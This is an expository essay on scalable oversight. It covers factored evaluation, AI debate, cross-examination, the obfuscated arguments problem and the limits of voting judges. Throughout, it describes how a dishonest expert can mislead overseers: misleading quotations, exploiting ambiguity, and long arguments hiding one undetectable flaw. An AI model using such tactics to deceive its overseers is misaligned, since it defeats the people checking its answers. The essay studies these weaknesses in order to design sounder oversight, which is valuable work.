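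The judges also tended to believe what they read. They gave true claims higher ratings than false ones, but the average rating was above 50% for most false claims too. Practically everyone gave certain true claims high ratings, but no false claim got low ratings as consistently. The experts who wrote the false claims thought these claims were much more obviously false than the judges did. Someone who has read a review can easily underestimate how convincing a misleading quotation is to someone who hasn't.

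Using a very low percentile can correct for this trust, because the result then depends on the judge who wasn't convinced. But one confused judge can also reject a true claim, and at depth 2 most true claims failed.

### Rating one claim instead of comparing two answers

The judges in the film experiment rated single claims, whereas factored evaluation asks a judge to choose between two answers. Rating claims singly could have hurt the results. A judge who tends to believe things will overrate a false claim, but would probably overrate a rival true claim too, so the bias would partly cancel out in a comparison. Comparing the weakest steps of two trees would also remove the need for a threshold, which caused a lot of trouble in the experiment.

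A rival answer would also have given the honest expert more to say. The honest expert could only use quotations to rebut a false claim that a film is about high-school students. With a pair of answers, that expert could have built a tree for the claim that the characters are adults.

A judge who must choose between two answers will pick the false one if it is backed by a vivid quotation and the true one by indirect evidence, whereas Ought's rule could reject both. The high precision in this experiment depended on being able to reject most claims, which a judge choosing between two answers can't do.

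The experiment also left out the search for good sub-questions, because an expert had already laid out the argument and the judges only had to check it. In Shah's terms, it tested the weak assumption, that people can verify a tree somebody else has found. Success would not have shown that judges can find a decisive point themselves.

### Which decisive points the judges missed

The most useful part of the film experiment may be Ought's examination of the trees that judges got wrong. Using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, Ought found 9 false acceptances and 12 false rejections among the 49 trees. (The rates in the table above imply 8 false acceptances at this setting, and Ought doesn't explain the difference.) It then read the 21 misjudged trees and listed what seemed to have contributed substantially to each mistake. A mistake could have several causes.

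In eight of the nine false acceptances, the judges didn't notice that important evidence was missing. The claim about the film banned in China is typical. The argument lacked something decisive, and no quotation from a review can show that the review leaves something out.

A sentence of explanation would have helped here, and a question might have too. In the earlier game, the judge could have asked what exactly the critic was glad about, and might have received a quotation about the film's artistic take on history. The fixed trees stopped experts from changing their argument halfway through, but they also stopped judges from following up a suspicion.

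Other false claims survived because a quotation was misleading without its context. Ought describes the pattern with two probabilities. Write *S* for the false claim, *q* for a short quotation and *t* for the full text of the review. Then

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

Someone who read only the quotation should have considered the claim about "high-school activists" more likely than not, though the whole review made it very unlikely. The words "kids" and "brats" alone give a reader good reason to think of teenagers, so the judges who believed the claim weren't being careless.

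To correct the impression, the rebutting expert had to find a quotation of at most 200 characters that cancelled out the first one. Sometimes the limit was simply too tight, and about 300 characters would have been enough. In other cases the relevant context was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. Figurative language and irony made this worse, because the literal reading was often more plausible to someone who saw a sentence in isolation. Ought counted ambiguous or figurative evidence as a cause in three of the nine trees.

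Scattered evidence also led judges to reject true claims. In six of the twelve false rejections, the support for the main claim was ambiguous or too indirect for a convincing small tree. In Ought's example, a film review lists what a woman named Ruth puts up with before she snaps: an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a man revving his truck in front of her in traffic, and a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but no single sentence reveals much about the film's quality, so an expert who must prove with short quotations that the critic liked it has very little to quote.

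The steps themselves were often too hard. Ought listed complexity as a cause in eight of the nine false acceptances, and seven of those also involved missing evidence. Judges had to weigh a quotation against a rebuttal, or notice that a subclaim was slightly narrower than the claim it supported. The argument by induction works only if the splitting reaches questions that a judge can settle without help. Many of the questions at the bottom of these trees were still too hard for that, even though splitting had made them shorter.

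In eight of the twelve false rejections, the expert who built the tree contributed to the error, for example by writing a vague main claim or an overly specific subclaim, or by choosing poor evidence. Five of the twelve claims counted as true were ambiguous, and three of the nine counted as false were not necessarily false. Ought had taken the expert's confidence as the correct answer, so the judges may have been partly right in these cases. Having several people check each claim beforehand would have made the test more reliable and might have raised the scores somewhat.

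Ought suggested fixes for most of these problems but had not tried them. The most important was to treat each rebuttal as a claim, with its own supporting quotations and its own rebuttal. The honest expert could then write that the activists are adults and quote the line about one being a college graduate. This would also have directly addressed the missing-evidence cases, though we can't tell from the experiment whether honest or malicious experts would have gained more.

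### How the programme ended

In its January report, Ought said that next time it would recruit more participants so that nobody had to judge several steps of the same tree, choose the settings in advance, control how much text each judge saw, and have people write the claims independently of the trees. It wanted to show that accuracy rises with tree depth and then move on to much longer texts. It wrote that a depth-5 tree should reliably settle a wider range of claims than a depth-2 tree. Eventually, it wanted people who knew nothing about a subject to spot-check complex arguments by experts in it.

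Ought ran no more factored evaluation experiments after the end of 2019. It turned to building Elicit, which was at first a tool that helped people make forecasts. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (October 2020) still listed factored evaluation among several "yet unproven approaches" that might be necessary for training AI to reason better than people do. Ought's case for the new direction was largely that it wanted good reasoning to be cheap and plentiful, and human work was too expensive for that.

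Ought's plan for Elicit kept the old idea that users should be able to inspect and evaluate parts of the system's reasoning, even when they couldn't evaluate the whole process. Ought planned to use forecasting as a test case for delegating thinking to machines more generally.

Owain Evans, one of the researchers on the film experiment, announced its results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, later asked in the comments whether this was the final update. Dai wrote that the experiments "do not seem very conclusive" and that Ought had talked about doing more but didn't seem to have reported any. Dai also asked what had happened, and what it implied about whether alignment schemes of this kind could work.

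After Elicit had become an assistant for reading scientific papers, Stuhlmüller called it "the natural continuation" of Ought's work with human participants. By his account, language models could now do tasks that had previously needed people, and working on a real product had narrowed the gap between what the research assumed and how people would use such a system.

The work that continued was mostly on factored generation, however. Stuhlmüller described Elicit as answering a scientific question by generating sub-questions, finding relevant papers, answering each sub-question from an abstract, and summarising the results. It also has no malicious expert, so it could work very well without showing that a judge can choose correctly when one side is trying to mislead.

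Checking became a practical problem again. Stuhlmüller wrote that training on human examples had brought misrepresentations down to about 10%, which was "obviously still unacceptable." Stuhlmüller listed eight techniques that might reduce them further, including debate, voting among models and feedback from users. Another of the eight was to split up the verification of a claim by generating and testing ways it could be wrong, which is close to factored evaluation.

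In August 2022, someone asked Ought whether anyone was still researching factored cognition, the broader idea of dividing thinking into small pieces. Ought wasn't sure anyone outside Elicit was, though it could name a few interested researchers at universities and AI companies.

### Did the method fail, or was the test too small?

One answer to Dai's second question is that the results count against the method. The film experiment was easy in many ways. The reviews were a page long, and the judges could have understood them. The claims were supposed to be clearly true or clearly false, and required only a small inference from the text. The experts who wrote them knew what Ought was hoping to find. If people can't reliably check arguments about film reviews with these advantages, there is little reason to expect them to do better with physics or surgery.

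The types of mistake support the same conclusion. A reviewer's attitude often comes from the text as a whole, and a judge who sees one piece can't tell what the other pieces would add. With more levels of subclaims, more judges would have this difficulty, because each would still see only one piece. Wentworth's complaint about dividing up intellectual work would apply fairly strongly here.

The other answer is that the trees were too small to test the idea. According to the argument by induction, people can settle hard questions by adding more levels of easy ones. An average of 4.2 steps is too few for that. The expert who wanted to show that the activists were adults needed just one more level of argument, for a subclaim and two or three quotations. Ought also expected larger trees to help with reviews like the one about Ruth, because an expert could discuss several details separately and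 then argue for their combined effect.

Ought probably didn't build bigger trees because they would have taken far more work. If every claim has three subclaims, a tree of depth 2 has four steps, about the average in the film experiment, while a tree of depth 5 has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121. With seven or eight judges for each step, a depth-5 tree would need about 900 judgments for one claim, and 49 claims would need around 44,000. Ought had collected 1,552 at depth 2. Experts would also have to write all the subclaims and find quotations and rebuttals for them in reviews that might not contain enough material.

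If this defence is right, adding subclaims at depth 2 should have raised accuracy at least a little over depth 1, but there was no clear sign that it did. Deeper trees also have more steps that might fail, and under a weakest-link rule each extra step is another chance to reject a true claim.

Neither of Ought's experiments settles which of these answers is right, because neither measured how well the full procedure works. Judges in the album game questioned rival experts about two answers, but the game produced no success rate. Ought measured success only in the film experiment, where judges didn't ask questions or compare answers. The results are evidence against limiting experts to short quotations when they rebut a fixed argument. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if the honest expert could explain what was missing and the judge could ask about it.

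Supporters of factored evaluation claim that judges who see only small pieces can reach sound verdicts on the whole. Ought's experiments with people were inconclusive and gave little evidence for this claim, which is a problem for anyone deciding whether to rely on the method. Ought thought it might be worth starting again with something even simpler than film reviews, such as arguments about arithmetic.

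## Can a dishonest expert defend a false answer whose flaw no sub-question finds?

The theory of debate offers some hope that the answer is no. Irving and colleagues give the example of a dispute over how many primes lie below some large number. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose a dishonest expert claims there are 78,499 and must then say how many of those lie below half a million. If the expert correctly says 41,538, that leaves 36,961 for the upper half, which is one too many. The honest expert therefore disputes the upper half, and the dishonest expert has to split it in the same way. After twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge, who could never have counted the primes, only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

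Irving and colleagues proved that, with optimal play, debate can settle any question in the class PSPACE. This class contains every question that a computer could answer with unlimited time and an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A judge who can only check one finished answer can settle questions in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

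Optimal play means that both experts always make the best possible move, however much computing it takes. In the dispute about primes, the honest expert must be able to count the primes in each half to know which half contains the miscount. Irving and colleagues described the result as only an analogy for debates with real people and AI models. They left it to experiments to determine whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

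### Debates about icebergs

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, February 2020) describes such experiments, which a team at OpenAI ran with people in the second half of 2019. The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader must say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the cube melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the bubble weighs almost nothing.) The team had also tried questions about hidden texts, but preferred physics because judges have to deal with unfamiliar concepts. These judges therefore had a skill gap rather than an information gap.

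Barnes and colleagues had one expert honestly defend the right answer and another defend a wrong one. They wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them and could question the experts. The dishonest expert could dodge questions, pretend not to understand them, or change the subject by asking a new question. The expert could also break the problem down in a misleading way and then make only true statements about the pieces.

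The team responded with a stricter format. In each round, the experts made a few short claims and objected to each other's. They then took up one disputed objection in the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. This made dodging harder, but it gave the dishonest expert more to gain from ambiguity. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside, the dishonest expert argued as follows:

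1. When the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases.
2. Therefore the water spills over.

If the honest expert disputes the first claim, "the iceberg" turns out to mean only the ice, whose displacement does increase. If the honest expert disputes the second, "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together. The water would spill over if their combined displacement increased, but that displacement does not increase. Each claim is true in one sense of "the iceberg", but no single sense makes both true, which is difficult to explain to a judge in 250 characters.

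The team's remedy was cross-examination. The honest expert can question a copy of the dishonest expert from earlier in the debate, who doesn't know which claim the honest expert will dispute. Here the honest expert would ask whether "displacement" covers the ice and air or just the ice. If the copy answers consistently, the honest expert disputes whichever claim that answer makes false. If the answers vary, the honest expert shows the judge the contradiction. Copying an AI model is easy, but with people the team had to replay the debate from the earlier point or bring in a teammate who had seen only the start.

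Cross-examination also extends the theoretical result from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose shortest proof may be exponentially long. The team reported that it seemed to help in practice too. Factored evaluation probably needs something similar even more than debate does, because each judge sees only one step and would never notice that an expert had used a word differently in another step.

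### A hundred steps, one of them wrong

Cross-examination helps when the honest expert knows what is wrong with an argument but has trouble pinning it down. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest expert can often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither expert can locate. They named this harder case the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose a false answer rests on 100 steps, all of which must hold, and exactly one is wrong. Settling any one step would take a long argument of its own. The honest expert has worked out the correct answer another way, and so knows that this argument contains an error. But no step looks worse than the rest, so the honest expert can truthfully say only that each one is 99% likely to be sound. If the honest expert disputes a step at random, it will be sound 99 times in 100, and the dishonest expert will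 then win.

Suppose a true answer rests on 100 sound steps, and the dishonest expert is the critic. This expert says that there must be an error somewhere, that nobody can say where, and that each step taken alone is 99% likely to be sound. The judge then hears the same arguments from the two sides as when the answer is false.

Checking only some of an argument's steps raises a judge's confidence slowly. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and the judge starts out thinking it equally likely that all of them are sound or that exactly one is flawed. After checking ten random steps and finding them all sound, the judge should be only 53% confident that the whole argument is sound. That confidence should rise to 67% after 50 successful checks and 91% after 90.

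A dishonest expert can easily build such an argument. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic for defending a false claim *F*. The expert picks a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, then claims that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true. An opponent who can't tell whether *A* is true doesn't know which claim to attack. The expert then splits both claims in the same way, using new statements. Seven rounds of splitting produce 128 claims, of which only one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

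Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. To argue that it is prime, a dishonest expert picks some number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The honest expert knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to do much of the work of factoring the number to say which.

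Barnes and Christiano don't expect this argument to fool a judge for long. The honest expert could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor means little, whereas a mistake in the proof behind the quick test would be much easier to find. In physics, Barnes and Christiano found no comparable way for the honest expert to expose the flaw. They wrote flawed arguments about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and believed they could do the same for every physics question they had been studying. An honest physicist may feel that an argument approaches the problem in a suspiciously messy way, but that feeling comes from years of solving problems, and a judge without that experience has no reason to trust it.

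The evidence for this comes from examples rather than measurements. A commenter asked whether anyone had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, and the answer was "Not systematically." Some of the flaws might therefore be easier to find than Barnes and Christiano thought.

If they are right, factored evaluation has the same problem. A judge might well understand the decisive point, but nobody knows which sub-question leads to it. Judges who worked through the complete tree would eventually reach the bad step, but this would take the enormous amount of work that Ought ran into. Ought's rule of following only one branch doesn't help, because the honest expert can't tell which branch to pick.

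### Why not turn down every long argument?

A judge could refuse to believe any long argument in which every step must hold. This would stop the dishonest expert from winning with such an argument, but many true answers need them too. Barnes and Christiano began writing out honest arguments for two of their physics questions as trees of claims. Each tree had about 30 claims when it was less than half finished. To side with the honest expert at the bottom of the tree, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

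Experts don't usually reach their conclusions through arguments like these. A physicist may see the answer almost at once, using concepts that took years to learn. To convince a layperson, the physicist has to justify those concepts or do without them, which makes the argument much longer. Barnes and Christiano suspect that experts can be justifiably 90% sure of far more things than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time.

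If the judge rejects long arguments, the dishonest expert can also attack an honest 100-step argument just by saying that one step is probably wrong, without finding it. If both answers need long arguments, the judge rejects both and has to guess. The method would then work mainly on questions with short arguments, where people need the least help.

### Writing the whole argument out

In the comments on *Debate update*, a reader suggested that both experts write out their full arguments at the start, in language the judge can follow. The honest expert could then look for an unsupported claim and quote it. The reply was that this works only when the full argument is short enough to write down.

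Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved a set of theorems about a version of this idea in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. One expert writes out the entire argument, down to steps that a person could judge directly. The other reads it and points to one step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

The argument with 100 steps doesn't meet this requirement, because its steps are large claims. The dishonest expert would also have to write out the support for each one, and some small step in that support would be plainly wrong. The honest expert can find it by going through the steps one at a time. For RSA-2048, the dishonest expert would have to rule out every possible factor individually, which would take more steps than any computer could write.

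Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest expert can win this kind of debate with work roughly proportional to the argument's length, even if the dishonest expert has unlimited computing power. The number of steps that people must judge stays the same however long the argument is. The proof assumes that the experts can accurately predict how a person would judge any step.

They also dealt with steps on which people disagree. In their example, an AI model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study as badly flawed. The model must also predict how many people would agree with leaving it out, say 75%. If the other model objects, human raters look at the study, and the first model wins if roughly 75% of them agree. This version requires that small changes in people's judgments not affect the final answer too much. The more they affect it, the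 more judgments the judge has to collect.

The main limitation is length. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a version of an argument that people are able to judge can easily be too long for an AI system to write, even when the system's own reasoning is quite short. Researchers want to split up arguments because they hope to avoid writing them out in full.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

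A programmer who reviews a tangled piece of code often can't find the bug but can confidently say that there is one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a debate in which that kind of knowledge is enough. One expert, the prover, gives an answer and argues for it. The other, the estimator, never has to point out an error and only gives probabilities. The debate runs like this:

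1. The prover answers the root question, and the estimator says how likely each possible answer is to be right. The prover scores more if the estimator's probabilities favour the prover's answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
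4. If these imply a different probability for the current claim, the prover gains the difference after predicting its direction correctly, or loses it after predicting wrongly.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the experts repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. At the bottom, a person judges the last claim, and the experts use this verdict for the final score.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses, and the stakes increase with every round.

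In the earlier example of a false answer with 100 steps, treated here for simplicity as one round of subclaims, the estimator labels the answer false, with exactly one wrong step, and gives each step a 99% chance of being sound. Neither the estimator nor the dishonest prover can locate the error. If the prover picks a step and claims that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is sound and loses 0.99 in the one case where it is wrong. Its average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0, even though nobody has found the error, and claiming "too high" does no better.

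An honest prover can gain very little by correcting a lie, though. Suppose all 100 steps are sound and the estimator lies, again saying that exactly one is wrong and giving each a 99% chance of being sound. The honest prover says "too low" and gains 0.01 every time. A difference of 0.01 between honesty and dishonesty is a very weak signal for training a model.

To rule out such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, where the errors may be related in any way. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

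P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

An argument with a small ρ is sturdy. Their example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. With 99 studies, 66 are favourable and 50 make a majority, so at least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. An estimator who denies the claim must therefore give each favourable study, on average, about a 26% chance of being wrong, and an honest prover can win a large amount by disputing one of those estimates. If only 50 of the 99 studies were favourable, a single mistake would overturn the claim.

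| Argument | False subclaims needed to overturn it | ρ | Chance that one random check finds a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority decides, and 66 of 99 studies are favourable | 17 | about 4 | 26% |
| A majority decides, and 50 of 99 studies are favourable | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All 100 steps must hold | 1 | 100 | 1% |

The last column assumes that the conclusion is false, that just enough subclaims are false to overturn it, and that the judge checks only subclaims the prover says are true.

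Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that in a debate with *d* rounds of splitting, an honest prover who has a stable argument, and can answer every subclaim in it, scores at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average against any estimator. They also proved that for any prover, some estimator with not much more computing power can limit the prover's average score to roughly that amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover who lies half the time can therefore score only about half as much as an honest one with stable arguments.

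The second result doesn't require the prover's arguments to be stable. If a true answer has only unstable arguments, the honest prover does badly, because this kind of debate can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. The judge rejects both, so the error is false rejection rather than the more harmful false acceptance, but the problem Barnes and Christiano described remains for unstable arguments.

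The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure for constructing it needs the true answers, so in practice training would have to find one another way. The estimator's work also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims in each round. By the formula in the proof, ten subclaims would multiply it by more than a billion. The results hold on average over many questions and guarantee nothing about any single one. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and corrected the mistake, and later became co-authors.

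### Arguments that survive a few errors

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler method for the same stable arguments. One expert splits a claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. The second expert can win immediately by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, the second expert picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

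The critic doesn't have to know in advance which subclaims are false. In the example with 66 favourable studies, the conclusion is false only if at least 17 of them are wrong, so a dishonest expert can't rely on hiding a single error. If the conclusion is false, a critic who checks ten studies at random has about a 96% chance of finding a bad one.

With *d* levels, each debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. If every claim has 99 subclaims and there are three levels, the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim, and about 190 debates would catch a dishonest expert 95% of the time. Li and colleagues also proved that honesty is the best strategy for both experts on every individual question, not just on average. These results assume that the judge settles the final claims correctly.

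They also proved that if a method can use human judgment only by asking for verdicts, it cannot check a given argument with substantially fewer than ρ^*d* verdicts. When all of an argument's steps must hold, the judge has to check a large share of them, however cleverly the experts debate. The only ways around this are to find a more stable argument for the same answer or to know something about human judgment beyond its verdicts. Li and colleagues thought it implausible that anyone could get such knowledge by reading people's judgment like computer code, but left open whether some weaker assumption would help.

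Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, arrive at a similar condition while trying to do without the second expert. They object that debate requires two AI models of equal ability, at least one of which tells the truth, and that neither assumption may be realistic. They show that one untrusted expert is enough if the conclusion would still hold when a small proportion of the answers were wrong. If it would hold with up to 5% wrong, for example, a false conclusion requires more than 5% of the answers to be wrong, and 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding one, whether there are a thousand answers or a million. The rest of their method prevents the expert from changing the other answers after learning which ones the judge will check.

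How useful all these results are depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, and nobody knows that number. Reviews of many independent studies often have stable arguments. A legal contract may not, since a misplaced comma can cost millions. Proofs and physics calculations don't, because a mistake in one step can ruin the result. The new methods may therefore not work on the physics questions where the problem was found.

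Chen and colleagues suggest that people could make many tasks more robust by rewording questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That helps with careless mistakes, but not much with an argument in which every step must hold. When five people answer each of 100 questions, three wrong answers out of 500 are enough to change the conclusion if all three are to the same question. For mathematical steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check and reserving debate for less exact evidence.

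### What the tests have covered

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train small language models (one to eight billion parameters) in prover-estimator debate, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. Stronger AI models judged the final claims. The training mostly didn't work. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the smallest prover barely changed its behaviour. In a sample debate with a medium-sized model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had the passage.

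Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives in theory don't automatically produce good behaviour in training, but that their results don't refute the theory. They argue that small models alone don't explain the failure, and list small models, shallow debates and unreliable verdicts on the final claims as likely causes. One experiment can't separate these explanations. They also didn't include any arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so they couldn't test whether the method handles obfuscated arguments.

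Questions about a passage are a poor test of whether a dishonest expert can defend a false answer whose flaw no sub-question finds. The honest expert has read the passage and usually knows that an answer is false because of something in it. They can check each claim in a long argument against a few thousand words of text. Even in Ought's experiments with film reviews, the rebutting expert's main difficulty was showing the flaw through short quotations. With an obfuscated argument, the honest expert has good reason to think an answer is false but can't find the mistake in the case for it. A test would need questions where this can happen, and dishonest experts who have had time to learn how to exploit them.

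## How do mistakes on single steps affect the final choice?

The argument by induction assumes that judges never make a mistake once they have the right replies. Real judges do make mistakes, and they have more chances to make them when an answer depends on many steps.

In Ought's film experiment, a claim tree passes only if all its steps pass. Suppose that judges pass a sound step 90% of the time and that mistakes on different steps are independent. A true answer with four steps, about the average in that experiment, then passes with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%. A true answer with 42 steps passes with probability 0.9⁴², or about 1%. For the 42-step answer to pass 90% of the time, judges would have to pass each sound step about 99.75% of the time, or make about one mistake in 400.

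| Steps in a true answer | Survives if judges pass 90% of sound steps | Survives if judges pass 99% | Pass rate needed to survive nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 96% | 97.4% |
| 42 | 1% | 66% | 99.75% |
| 121 | 0.0003% | 30% | 99.91% |

The last row is the depth-5 tree in which every claim has three subclaims.

At its best settings, Ought accepted 10 of 24 true claims at depth 2. By the same arithmetic, that result would correspond to each sound step passing about 81% of the time. At that rate, a true answer with 42 steps would be accepted about once in 6,000 attempts. This estimate is rough because the acceptance rate depended heavily on Ought's settings and some of the trees contained weak steps.

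Judges also reject more false answers when trees are long. Suppose a false answer has exactly one flawed step, which judges wrongly pass 10% of the time. The answer gets through 7% of the time with four steps and 0.13% of the time with 42. At either length, a true answer is nine times as likely to pass as a false one. Acceptance is therefore equally strong evidence for an answer at both lengths, but a judge comparing two 42-step answers will nearly always see both fail. Tolerating a few failed steps doesn't help much, because the true answer would fail 4.2 steps on average and the false one 5, and chance alone shifts these counts by about two.

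Mistakes also build up in a tree of questions, because a wrong verdict at the bottom becomes a wrong reply for the judge above. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a formula for problems that split into the same number of parts at each level, all of which must be answered correctly. Suppose judges at the bottom choose correctly 95% of the time, and each judge above them needs three correct replies and, given those, also chooses correctly 95% of the time. The root judge then gets the right answer 81% of the time with one level of sub-questions, 51% with two and 13% with three.

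All these figures depend on mistakes being independent. Without that assumption, Aksu shows only that if judges pass each sound step 90% of the time, a true answer with four steps survives between 60% and 90% of the time. It survives most often if the mistakes occur together, for example because one badly written argument confuses all its judges while the others confuse nobody. For 42 steps the range is 0% to 90%, so the 1% figure could be far too low.

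One error can also make later failure more likely. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), several studies of AI models on long tasks fit this pattern. Judges who each see one step of a fixed claim tree have some protection from this because they never read each other's verdicts, whereas judges in the question game rely on them.

### Asking several judges

Letting several judges vote on each step can reduce mistakes. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right 33% of the time, exactly four are right 41% of the time, and exactly three are right 20% of the time. The majority is therefore right about 94% of the time.

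That is much better than using one judge, but a true answer with 42 steps would still pass only 8% of the time. Using nineteen judges per step would raise this above 90%, but would require about 800 judgments for one answer.

A cheaper rule is to keep collecting votes until one option leads by a fixed number *k*. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and there are two options, the rule picks the right one with probability

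1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

With judges who are right 80% of the time, requiring a lead of five votes makes the verdict right 99.9% of the time and takes about eight votes on average. An answer with a thousand times as many steps would need a lead only about five votes larger.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this rule on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. At each step, a small, cheap AI model repeatedly proposed a move, and the system made whichever move first led by three votes. The system completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

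The result shows that a very long chain of steps can succeed, but these steps were unusually favourable. Each prompt contained the current position and a complete strategy, so there was one right move, and nobody was trying to make the model choose the wrong disk. The model's mistakes were rare and scattered. When Meyerson and colleagues ran it twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. They also discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, because those replies accounted for many of the mistakes that recurred on the same step.

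Voting works only if judges are more likely to be right than wrong. If a misleading quotation leaves each judge with a 40% chance of choosing correctly, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that further. Ought's judges gave most false claims an average rating above 50%, so this could easily have happened in the film experiment.

The size of the majority also affects how reliable a panel's choice is. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives an example with 14 independent advisers, each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split eight to six. With five judges who are each right 80% of the time, a three-to-two majority is no more reliable than a single judge, while a unanimous vote is right 99.9% of the time. In Ought's question game,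 the judge one level up received only the winning reply. If a panel had chosen that reply, the judge would also need to know the vote count.

### When judges make the same mistake

Suppose that one in ten sound steps is written so confusingly that each judge has only a 20% chance of passing it, while each judge passes the other steps about 87% of the time. The average is still 80%, but the majority of five is now right about 89% of the time rather than 94%. Even a thousand judges couldn't raise that above 90%, because the majority would get every confusing step wrong. Aksu proves more generally that as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate falls only to the share of cases in which something the voters have in common makes them more likely to be wrong than right.

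If a true answer has a 90% chance of surviving each step, an answer with 42 steps again survives only about 1% of the time, even with an unlimited number of judges.

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much a group of similar judges is worth. Let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' mistakes, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make them together. Then *n* judges are worth about

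*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However many judges vote, this number never exceeds 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI models from seven model families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation between their mistakes was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

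Kohli also gave the models a task closer to factored evaluation, choosing the better of two replies to a prompt. The majority was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single model was right 95.5% of the time. Here too, the nine models were equivalent to about two independent judges. More elaborate ways of combining the votes barely helped. The established methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even though some of them could use the correct answers to weight the models.

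People may be less likely to make the same mistakes as one another. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people was worth between four and six independent judges on the sentence tasks. But the correct answer in those tasks was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading counts as correct, so the test can't detect the mistakes that would most reduce a human panel's accuracy.

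Some evidence also favours panels. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four AI models from different developers solve each problem separately and took the most common answer. On 30 hard competition problems in mathematics, this panel got 70.0% right with one attempt per model, while taking the most common of 32 attempts by a single model gave 43.3%. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on another, larger mathematics test, but only 77% of the time on graduate-level science questions from GPQA. Liu found that in the unanimous mistakes the models had applied the same convention or rule of thumb, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question needed another.

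The mathematics results probably overstate how much voting would help factored evaluation. A mathematics problem has one right answer and many wrong ones, so models that make mistakes usually disagree with each other, and the right answer can win with two votes out of four. But when judges choose between two replies, every mistaken vote goes to the same false reply, which the malicious expert has written to appeal to as many judges as possible.

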